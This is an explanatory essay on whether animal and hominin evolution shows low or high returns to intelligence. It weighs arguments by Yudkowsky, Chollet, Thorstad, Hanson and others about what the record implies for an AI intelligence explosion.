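# Animal minds, human culture and the returns to intelligence

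## What "returns to intelligence" means and the record to be explained

Returns to intelligence are the extra achievement, or extra surviving offspring, that come from an added unit of cognitive ability or of the resources that produce it. The word "returns" comes from economics. A farmer's tenth sack of fertiliser usually adds less wheat than the first, which economists call diminishing returns. Biologists who study why brains grow have long asked whether intelligence has diminishing returns too, and anyone trying to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) faces the same question.

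Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years. Apes, whales, elephants, crows, parrots and octopuses all solve problems flexibly, and they evolved this ability largely independently. Yet only humans have landed on the Moon, and no nonhuman lineage has entered a runaway, in which gains in intelligence lead to further gains at a growing pace. Some people take this as evidence that AI will not enter one either. Others reply that the history of animals is weak evidence about machines, though they disagree about why.

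### Intelligence as problem-solving

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems across many kinds of task. The definition leaves out consciousness and emotion, and it treats this ability as a matter of degree.

Many researchers reject that last step. In *Beyond Brain Size*, Logan, Avin and colleagues object that biologists have not defined terms such as "complex cognition" well enough to test them, and that comparisons between species tend to measure other animals against human abilities, which almost guarantees that humans rank highest. Researchers also disagree about what to test. According to Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind*, comparative psychologists set animals puzzles in the laboratory, while behavioural ecologists prefer to ask how well an animal solves the problems of its own habitat. A green heron that throws an object into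 the water to lure fish does well by the ecologists' standard, however it might score on a number test.

These objections seriously weaken fine rankings, such as those of dolphins against chimpanzees, but they weaken the puzzle much less, because the gap to be explained is too wide for any reweighting of the tasks to close.

### Reinvestment and the factor k

The idea of runaway machine intelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man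 need ever make".

Good's argument depends on reinvestment, the use of gains in intelligence to produce further gains. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates reinvestment with the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. For intelligence, k is the size of the next gain that one unit of gain makes possible.

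Suppose an AI system improves by 100 points on some scale, then uses that improvement to improve itself again. The table gives the size of each later gain.

| k | First gain | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.02 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 122 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 102,400 |

With k at 0.5, the system improves, but its total gains never exceed 200 points. With k just above 1, the gains compound slowly, like interest, and with k at 2 they compound very quickly. Yudkowsky calls these cases "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion", and uses the modern world economy, which grows roughly exponentially, as the model for combustion.

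How long a round takes matters as much as k. The first human-made reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6 percent, came out after a delay. Had k reached 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Nor does k have to stay constant: if the easy improvements run out first, it falls as the process goes on. (Yudkowsky presents the reactor as a simple case to think with, and says outright that no argument by analogy is intended.)

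A crow that solves problems well may get more food, but it has almost no way to use that food to improve its brain. Larger or better brains spread through a lineage only by births and deaths, over many generations. So the absence of runaway growth in intelligence among animals could mean that extra intelligence was worth little, or that animals had no quick way to use one gain to produce the next. Yudkowsky, who thinks hominin evolution shows large returns, holds the second view.

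### From tissue to ability, from ability to offspring

Two separate returns connect a brain to its owner's descendants. The cognitive return is the ability gained from more brain tissue. The fitness return is the number of surviving offspring gained from more ability. Natural selection acts on the two multiplied together, less the cost of the tissue:

net gain in offspring = (ability per unit of tissue × offspring per unit of ability) − offspring lost to the cost of the tissue

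In a hypothetical case, a mutation gives an animal 10 percent more brain tissue and, as a result, 10 percent more ability, which is a strong cognitive return. The added ability raises its number of surviving offspring by 0.5 percent, but feeding the extra tissue lowers that number by 1 percent. The mutation dies out, and a biologist looking at the fossils a million years later finds only small brains. The biologist could not tell from those fossils that bigger brains had made these animals cleverer.

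Yudkowsky gives the example of a hunter who can already outwit the average deer. More brainpower would not help the hunter catch more deer, so a more efficient brain design would lead to a smaller brain that does the same work. The human brain also uses a lot of energy, roughly 20 percent of the body's total by Yudkowsky's figure.

How much can be learned about AI from the animal record depends on this distinction. A company that builds AI systems pays for ability directly, whether or not that ability would have helped an ape raise more young. Evidence of a weak fitness return therefore does not carry over to machines. Evidence of a weak cognitive return might, although a computer program may gain more or less from extra chips than a brain gains from extra neurons.

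### Three measures of brain size

Fossils preserve skulls but not behaviour, so most of the long-run evidence is about brain size. The three common ways to measure it give conflicting results.

The simplest measure is absolute brain size. The sperm whale ranks first, with a brain of up to 8 kilograms compared with 1.3 kilograms in humans, according to *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*. But larger animals generally have larger brains, and few people think cows are cleverer than ravens, even though cows have much bigger brains.

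The encephalization quotient (EQ) is meant to correct for this. It is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. Harry Jerison, the psychologist who introduced the measure, took a mammal's expected brain mass to be 0.12 times its body mass to the power of two thirds, with both masses in grams. For a 65-kilogram person that comes to about 194 grams, so a brain of 1,350 grams gives an EQ of about 7. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* lists EQs of 2.2 to 2.5 for chimpanzees and 1.4 to 1.7 for gorillas.

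EQ has problems too. Capuchin monkeys score higher than the great apes, although the great apes behave more flexibly. The baseline is also doubtful. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) found that the relation between brain and body mass in mammals is a curve even on logarithmic axes, where biologists had routinely fitted a straight line. A straight line overestimates the expected brain size of the largest animals, so whales and elephants look less encephalized than they should.

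A count of neurons, the cells that process information, is a better measure of a brain's resources. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the cells in the brain of one adult male African elephant. They found 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but 97.5 percent were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a large part in controlling movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer that supports much of planning and reasoning, had only a third as many neurons as a human's. The researchers took this as support for the idea that humans owe their abilities to an unusually large number of cortical neurons.

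Evidence against the idea appeared within six months. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands and estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex.

| Species | Brain mass | EQ | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 1.3 | 5.6 billion |
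| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3.6 kg | 2.4 | 37.2 billion |
| Human | about 1.3 kg | 7–8 | 16.3 billion |

The elephant leads on mass, the human on EQ and the whale on neurons. The two teams used different counting methods, so the figures in the last column are only roughly comparable. Mortensen and colleagues compared their whales with human counts made by a similar method and found that the whales had a little under twice as many cortical neurons. Even that lead shows that the number of cortical neurons cannot by itself explain why humans build rockets and pilot whales do not. *Bird brains* describes how songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, which helps explain how crows can do so much with small brains.

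### The record

The timeline below draws on *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) for whales, elephants, apes and crows, and on *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023) for hominin brains and the first stone tools. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The date for the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils comes from *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence*. Population figures from before about 1800 are reconstructions, and the older ones could be off by a factor of two or more.

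| Years ago | Event | Brain size or world population |
|---|---|---|
| over 500 million | First animals with brains | |
| about 35 million | Brain growth in the ancestors of living whales | EQ about 1.4, up from about 0.5 |
| about 30 million | Sustained brain growth begins in the elephant lineage | EQ about 0.2 shortly before |
| 20–15 million | Dolphins and their close relatives branch off | EQ 4–5 in living dolphins |
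| within the last 18 million | Brain growth in apes | EQ 2.2–2.5 in living chimpanzees |
| about 15 million | Oldest known fossils of the crow family | living crows rival apes in EQ |
| 7 million onward | Australopiths and other early hominins | average 454 ml |
| 3.3 million | First known stone tools | |
| about 2.1 million | Hominin brain growth speeds up | average 1,012 ml in early and middle *Homo* |
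| about 315,000 | Oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils | average 1,443 ml in *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals |
| about 11,000 | Farming | roughly 5 million people |
| about 5,300 | Writing | roughly 15–45 million |
| about 260 | Industry | roughly 800 million |
| today | | over 8 billion |

Large brains evolved much later than the first brains. Mussini argues that almost all the traits human culture depends on, such as tool use and high general intelligence, evolved in the last 100 million years, and in mammals and birds mostly in the last 35 million or so. Even octopuses, which split from the vertebrate lineage nearly 600 million years ago, probably evolved their complex brains late. Mussini relies on EQ as a proxy for intelligence, which Logan and colleagues would dispute, and fossils of crows and parrots are scarce. Still, anyone who cites half a billion years of brains without a runaway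 is including a very long period when no known animal had a brain like a crow's, let alone an ape's.

Specialists disagree about whether hominin brain size grew gradually or in bursts. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 fossil skulls and found gradual growth within each species, faster in later species. That pattern would fit a feedback loop, for instance between brain size and culture or language. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped fossils into intervals of 100,000 years and found two bursts of growth, one from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and another starting about 700,000 years ago. A simple feedback loop would not easily explain the standstill of about 800,000 years between them.

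Achievement also doesn't always track brain size. The first known stone tools predate the growth in brains by more than a million years. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 millilitres. The species was about a metre tall and lived on an Indonesian island until some 50,000 years ago. The fastest gains in the human record came after brains had stopped growing. The average *Homo sapiens* brain was largest, at 1,499 millilitres, in the late Paleolithic, before farming, and *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes a shrinkage since then. Over the same period, the human population has grown more than a thousandfold.

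The stock of knowledge did grow. Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what an individual could invent alone. Mussini likens it to a ratchet, because each generation keeps the improvements it inherits and adds to them. Many animals learn from one another, and the tools of New Caledonian crows show hints of stepwise improvement, but the process has continued without an evident ceiling only in humans.

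There are three competing explanations of this record, with different implications for AI. The low-returns view is that extra intelligence seldom helps much, which is why evolution produced so little of it and why we should not expect runaway AI progress. The biological-limits view is that returns were always high, but the demands of brain tissue and the slowness of genetic change kept animals from exploiting them, and machines escape many of those limits. The cultural view is that humans pulled ahead more through accumulated knowledge than through individual brainpower, so a forecast for AI should consider how well AI systems share and build on what they learn, as well as how clever each one is.

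## The case that nature shows low returns to intelligence

The low-returns view rests on a short argument:

1. Brains evolved more than 500 million years ago, and clever animals have since evolved in many separate lineages.
2. If added intelligence paid well, and each gain helped to produce the next, at least one of those lineages would have entered a runaway.
3. No nonhuman lineage did.
4. So the returns to intelligence are probably modest, for machines as well as for animals.

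Premise 3 is hard to dispute. Madagascar, New Zealand and, for a long time, South America were isolated enough to serve roughly as repeated trials, and none produced a technological species. Premise 1 is true but weaker than it sounds, because large brains evolved so late. Mussini argues that the chance of humanlike intelligence has risen over time, as evolution produced more kinds of animal to build on, and concludes that *Homo sapiens* is probably the first species of its kind on Earth but unlikely to be the last. But lack of time doesn't easily explain the case of dolphins. Over the last 10 million years, some dolphin lineages gained relative brain size faster than hominins did, yet none developed anything like a human economy.

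The argument depends mostly on premise 2, that the absence of a runaway is a sign of low returns, but something else might have prevented one. Step 4 also moves from animals to machines with no reason given for why the two should be alike.

Serious authors hold only qualified versions of this argument. The closest to an unqualified version is probably *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, a 2017 essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who thinks a true superintelligence "would contradict, broadly, the lessons from evolutionary theory". Hoel imagines an organism fitter than every existing species in every environment, which would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, divide faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution can't produce such an organism, because a change that helps in one environment usually hurts in another, and Hoel thinks minds face the same trade-off across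 problems. In a later note he conceded that single AI systems now do well at many tasks, and said he expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime.

Hoel gives a good reason to think that no mind can be best at everything, but he doesn't give one for thinking that humans are near the limit. Whatever abilities people gave up, they outdo lizards at an enormous range of problems.

Other writers are more cautious. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a forum essay, says nobody knows whether intelligent experiment beats blind evolutionary discovery by enough to justify the resources it uses. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian calls a law of diminishing returns "very likely", but he is talking about adding cells to a brain.

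### A trait that selection removes

In a paper on "intrinsic negative feedback", the biologist Stefan Arold (2021) suggests that natural selection usually weeds out humanlike intelligence. By that he means "the intelligence that enables development of advanced technology-based societies like ours".

Arold reaches this conclusion by elimination. Flight, echolocation and the return to life in water each evolved several times, so even difficult adaptations evolve repeatedly when they are useful. He then considers the usual explanations for why humanlike intelligence evolved only once and finds them too weak. The human brain is more or less a scaled-up primate brain. In mice, giving a single gene, *Pax6*, a humanlike pattern of activity is enough to produce a primate-like increase in the cells that give rise to neurons. A large brain needs a lot of energy, but powered flight also required deep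 changes to the body. Young songbirds learn their songs from adults much as infants learn speech, and some dinosaurs had free forelimbs and grasping hands.

Arold also describes three kinds of harm that come with intelligence itself. Capuchin monkeys are clever tool users, but they also play harmful games such as eyeball poking, and their most common cause of death is fighting each other. In humans, he links the genes that build complex brains to mental and neurological illness, which affects about one person in four. The third kind of harm comes from using tools too successfully. Long-tailed macaques on some Thai islands open shellfish with stone tools and have severely depleted the shellfish as a result. If that continues, the tools will stop being worth using.

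Arold speculates that *Homo* escaped because its brain grew very quickly, as a side effect of other changes, when the species had only about 10 individuals per 100 square kilometres. A population that sparse would have suffered less from the social harms.

The argument by elimination is weaker than it looks, because the full set of ingredients could be rare even if each one is common. Arold concedes that nobody can currently estimate the odds of one species getting them all. The evidence for the harms is also thin, and he calls the capuchins an "anecdotal illustration".

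Even if he is right, lethal fights and mental illness lower the fitness return to cleverness without necessarily lowering the cognitive return, and AI models don't have to survive the dangers that young capuchins face in their troops. Of the three harms, only the macaques' depletion of the resource their skill exploits has an obvious counterpart for machines.

### Minds in their settings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, drew most of his evidence from humans in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it nearly line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he founded.

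Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. An octopus is specialised in being an octopus, he wrote, and a human in being human. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most possible problems are pure noise and the real world isn't, and he made the point with coins. One way to predict a coin is always to give heads a 73 percent chance, which works for exactly one kind of coin. Another is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives

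chance of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule puts the chance of tails at one in six. It can be used to estimate the bias of any coin, so it is more general than the fixed guess. A person is more general still, because they also notice repeating patterns such as heads, tails, tails. None of the three does better than chance on every conceivable sequence, but that hardly matters in a world with patterns. Yudkowsky clearly has the better argument here, and it also weakens much of Hoel's case.

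Chollet's argument about upbringing was stronger. Children who grow up without human culture never develop normal human abilities, and he described a smart human raised in the jungle as "but a hairless ape". Yudkowsky answered that species evolve to rely on whatever is always present. The visual cortex needs light in childhood to develop properly, but that doesn't mean light contains the instructions for seeing. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game.

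The Go example shows that a machine can sometimes do without inherited knowledge. But Go suits this approach because a program can easily play millions of games and find out at once who won, whereas a drug trial takes years. So part of Chollet's point still holds. A mind needs experience of its problem, and a better brain will help less where that experience is slow to get. Neither of them had measured how much less.

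Chollet also argued that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang later argued similarly that people with an IQ of 160 have never managed to raise anyone's IQ from 70 to 100. Chollet added that if intelligence were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, and that most of them don't.

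Yudkowsky answers with an argument from genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes to work together, and half the population carried each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for selection to favour the combination much. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species before it can work, so Einstein's brain can't have contained much that other human brains lack. The differences among people are small variations on one design, and they don't limit what a different design could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't limit what humans can do. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the entrepreneur Flo Crivello makes the simpler objection that every event is unprecedented until it first happens.

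This reply holds up, but it only removes a piece of evidence. Einstein's case doesn't show whether a mind with a hundred times the resources would be vastly more capable.

Yudkowsky also used chess to argue that a single mind could match what a civilization does. In one game, the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together in an online forum. This is decent evidence that human minds combine badly, but weaker evidence that one mind could match a civilization, because Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's games.

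### A civilization that already improves itself

In his essay, Chollet also considered civilization as a whole. He argued that science already improves itself, since better science yields better tools for doing science, but that its progress has been linear. By his estimate, physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had from 1900 to 1950. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he explained that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

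Chollet's claim is wrong as a general law about self-improving systems. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially, and Crivello pointed to population and output per person. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the essay but thought science had been speeding up too, because scientists use old results to get new ones.

But Yudkowsky himself calls steady exponential growth combustion, with k only a little above 1. The economy shows that a self-improving system needn't fizzle, but not that one will explode. Yudkowsky also "broadly" agreed with Chollet about the recent pace of science. He blamed human bureaucracy, which he expected a single unified AI to avoid, but offered no evidence for that diagnosis.

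Chollet even said that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In response, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with computers to work on but no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that AI progress might then go 50 times faster. By that guess, bottlenecks would cancel 95 percent of the added speed, much as Chollet would predict, but a year's progress would still take about a week. Bottlenecks would therefore slow growth without making an explosion impossible, contrary to Chollet's conclusion.

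Chollet's more recent statements are mostly about how to build AI. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, had "plateaued on true generalization", a judgement on one training method at one time. His laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build AI that improves itself through experience and speeds up science, The Decoder reported in 2025. A machine-written interview summary on Summify also lists recursive self-improvement among the lab's priorities. This is a surprising project for someone who once wrote that superhuman AIs would be no more able to develop a greater AI than any individual human is. It doesn't strictly contradict that view, because a system can improve itself repeatedly and gain less each time.

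### Improvements that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad makes an argument that doesn't rely on animals. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. Drug research fits this pattern, producing more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Smarter researchers would face the same problem, because depletion is "a feature of problems, not agents".

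If ideas get harder to find, that would explain low returns without any appeal to biology, so the explanation could apply to machines even if the argument from animals failed completely. Whether it rules out an intelligence explosion depends on whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. Suppose an AI system takes 12 months to double its ability, and each doubling also doubles the rate at which it does research. If every doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and growth slows. If every doubling takes only one and a half times as much, the next two take 9 months and then a little under 7, and growth speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's pond analogy, which implies that difficulty rises but not how fast, doesn't settle whether growth slows or speeds up.

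He also argues that one slow component can hold back a whole process. If nine tenths of a program's running time is eliminated, the program runs only ten times faster. He adds that rapid growth tends to end. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population in 2026.

His remaining argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess and Go programs.

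That last comparison is weaker than it sounds. Ratings in these games use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether returns look low or high here depends on the choice of scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

Thorstad's argument is also aimed at an extreme claim, so it could succeed and still leave a good deal of room for fast progress. He doubts that growth will continue through many factors of ten, but allows that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to him and other philosophical critics, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities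 quickly enough to matter for safety. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, since the time for each round of improvement would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. But he also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite in a finite time.

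### What the missing runaway can show

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, can put numbers on the argument from animals. The numbers here are only illustrative.

Start with even odds between low and high returns. Suppose that "no runaway among animals" has a probability of 0.9 if returns are low and 0.1 if they are high. Then the probability of low returns, given that no runaway happened, is

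0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 percent

That is a strong result, and it comes entirely from the 0.1, which assumes that high returns would almost certainly have produced a runaway. Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that biology would block a runaway even if returns were high, perhaps because brains cost too much energy or because genes change too slowly. With such a block in place, "no runaway" again has a probability of 0.9. Its overall probability under high returns becomes

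0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and the probability of low returns falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.74), or about 55 percent. The evidence has barely moved the even odds.

| Chance that biology blocks a runaway | Chance of no runaway if returns are high | Resulting probability of low returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 64% |
| 80% | 0.74 | 55% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 50% |

It is tempting to reply that there have been a great many clever species, and that one of them would surely have got through. But if the same obstacle stood in front of all of them, they don't count as separate trials. Suppose there were so many species that a runaway would have been certain under high returns without a block. The 0.1 then drops to zero, and with the chance of a block still at 80 percent, the probability of low returns rises only from 55 to 56 percent. (Humans belong in the calculation too, although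 they are hard to weigh, because only a lineage that got this far could ask the question.)

The strength of the argument depends on what held other species back. Arold's proposal weakens the inference to machines, although it at first appears to support low returns. If fights, illness and exhausted food supplies kept clever animals from leaving more offspring, there would have been no runaway growth in intelligence, however much ability the extra brain tissue added.

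## The case that returns are high and biology held them back

If biology blocked a runaway, its absence is weak evidence about returns either way. Anyone who thinks returns are high needs separate evidence, and Yudkowsky looks for it in hominins, whose brains roughly tripled in volume between the australopiths and modern humans. He bases one argument on the growth itself and another on how long it took.

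### Why a better brain could have been a smaller one

Energy that an animal uses for its brain can't go to its immune system. Suppose an extra calorie for the immune system would produce more surviving offspring than an extra calorie for the brain. Animals with slightly smaller brains and better defences will then leave more descendants, and the species will shift that way until an extra calorie has the same effect in either place. Near this equilibrium, an extra calorie is worth about the same in every organ.

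Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. The animal could keep its old ability and grow a smaller brain, or use the saved energy to think more. Which option selection favours depends on how quickly the returns to extra ability diminish.

In a hypothetical species, each unit of brain tissue reduces the number of surviving offspring by 5 per 100 animals. Each unit of tissue initially gives one unit of ability, and a better design later doubles that to two. The table shows how many surviving offspring each additional unit of ability adds per 100 animals.

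| Unit of ability | Value if returns fall sharply | Value if returns fall gently |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 4th | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 9, 8, 7, 6 |
| 5th to 8th | 1 each | 4 each |
| 9th to 12th | 0 | 3 each |
| 13th onward | 0 | 2 each |

With the old design, the species stops at four units of tissue whether returns fall sharply or gently, because a fifth would use 5 and bring in at most 4. With the new design, each unit of tissue brings two units of ability. If returns fall sharply, a third unit of tissue would bring in only 2, so the brain shrinks to two units and ability stays where it was. If returns fall gently, the brain grows to six units and ability triples. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it in total.

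Yudkowsky thinks hominins were in the second situation. He argues that organ size can evolve quickly, so if australopiths and humans had differed only in brain size, the change would have taken much less time. He concludes that hominin brains must have become better designed as well as larger. If better design led to larger brains, then neither the ability gained from extra brain tissue nor the offspring gained from extra ability can have been levelling off sharply.

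That conclusion is consistent with returns that diminish considerably, as they do in every row of the right-hand column. In this simple model, a more efficient design leaves the brain the same size if doubling an animal's ability halves the value of the next unit of ability. If better design was the only thing that changed, the growth of hominin brains implies that the combined return diminished more slowly than that.

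Other things surely changed too. Easier access to food isn't much of a problem for the argument. If the upkeep of tissue were 3.5 instead of 5, the old design would grow to eight units in the right-hand column but stay at four in the left, so growth would still point to gently falling returns. Competition is a bigger problem. If hominins were mostly outwitting one another, each gain by one raised the ability that the others needed to keep up, and brains could grow even if the extra ability was of little use for anything else. Yudkowsky grants a version of this for sexual selection, where being slightly cleverer than one's rivals may bring an outsized reward that an AI working on a problem in biology wouldn't get.

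He also considers brains in which one part scales badly, and compares them to meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes 1 unit of work, but the first hot dog takes 1, the second 2, and so on, so nine meals take 54 units. Even if buns took no work, 54 units would not be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs alone take 55. The growth of hominin brains suggests that no part of them had become that hard to scale.

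What a forecaster of AI would most like to know is what happens when a fixed design gets more hardware. Here Yudkowsky concedes that the fossils reveal very little, because design and size changed together. He concedes too that the pressure for size seems to have eased. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and plenty of people have large heads and mothers who survived the birth, so the width of the birth canal can't be the whole reason brains stopped growing. Perhaps more tissue no longer added much ability, or perhaps more ability no longer added many children. He can't tell which. (John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as his standard example of genius, had one child.)

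### How long the growth took

Some sceptics of machine intelligence hold that each equal step in ability needs exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky points out that hominins got from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* without anything like a hundredfold increase in brain size. This refutes the steepest versions of the sceptics' claim but not the milder ones. Brains still grew three- or fourfold, which is nearly two doublings, and each doubling could add the same amount of ability if that amount is large.

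His argument from time is more interesting. On his rough dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, an early human species, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from us. If intelligence had been getting much harder to improve, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He raises the objection that nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large, and replies that brain sizes, tools, campfires and the anatomy of the throat all seem to have changed at a steady or somewhat rising pace. The roughly 800,000-year standstill that Gingerich found in the fossils fits this poorly, although growth resumed afterwards.

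The number of years is also a poor measure of how much selection each step took if selection for intelligence was getting stronger. As hominins came to depend more on intelligence, it would have decided more of the competition among them. Suppose this selection was three times as strong in the second period as in the first. Then 1.8 million years in the second period would contain as much selection as 5.4 million in the first, and the later step would have taken more selection than the earlier one.

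Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains almost certainly rose, perhaps by a lot. His answer comes from population genetics. If a new mutation raises its carriers' offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N, then

chance that it spreads to everyone = 2s

generations it needs to do so = 2 ln(N) / s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population and takes about 875 generations to do so, or 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent has a 0.2 percent chance and takes more than 600,000 years. If the benefit of each new mutation had shrunk to almost nothing, brain evolution would have nearly stopped, even if selection strongly favoured intelligence overall.

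This is a good argument, but it sets a lower bound only on the fitness return, not on the cognitive return. Small gains in ability could have kept spreading because they happened to win mates or status. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility but considers it a strained reading of the evidence. He seems to dismiss it a little too quickly, given how much of hominin life was social.

He adds that if returns fell off steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans by now. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has displaced the others. This argument is less convincing, because chimpanzees weren't under the same pressure to become cleverer and the species that came closest to humans are extinct. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) suggest in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the first technological species may usually prevent a second, by occupying the niche a second would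 need or by wiping out its rivals.

### Evolution as a poor engineer

Even if greater intelligence offered high returns, natural selection was poorly suited to achieving them. It needs hundreds of generations to spread one good mutation, and it can't favor a change for its future benefits. Freely rotating wheels are efficient, and there is one inside ATP synthase, the molecule that recharges the energy supply of cells. Yet evolution has almost never produced a wheel, because a partly formed one is seldom useful.

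Most natural selection also acts on traits other than intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of the endless contest between immune systems and parasites, and note that even where intelligence helps, it often comes with slower maturation. An animal that will probably die young in a dangerous environment gains little from being able to learn.

Culture didn't remove the biological limits either, because people couldn't use farming, writing or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, which is why Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than human history. He also expects each step toward intelligence to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution. That is plausible for most steps, but he mentions self-replication as an exception. It came first in evolution, yet nobody had built a fully self-replicating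 machine when he wrote.

### Gains that spread and gains that stay put

The economist Robin Hanson disputed this picture in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson accepted that sets of tools sometimes improve one another in a burst. But he argued that such bursts usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had a large, lasting effect on the growth of the world economy. The gains from farming and industry also spread fairly widely, because outsiders could copy what worked.

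Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Few teams were better placed to start runaway improvement, but they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users, and that a single team or AI is unlikely to supply them all.

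Yudkowsky answered the point about spreading by comparing economic growth with evolution. China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3, because China could import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees couldn't import hominin genes, so hominins kept pulling away. The two men nearly agree that leaders stay ahead when their improvements don't spread. But whether improvements spread determines who gets the gains from intelligence, and leaves open how large those gains are.

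Engelbart's case bears more directly on the size of returns, since his team tried reinvestment and it didn't lead to much. Yudkowsky attributed this to the weak connection between what such a team produces and its ability to produce more. Better software didn't give Engelbart's engineers better brains. That seems right, but it also means that no human example can show what happens when the connection is strong.

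Yudkowsky acknowledges another weakness in the hominin evidence. The most impressive returns all come from one species, and a single lineage is weak evidence for a general law about intelligence, especially when it was not chosen at random.

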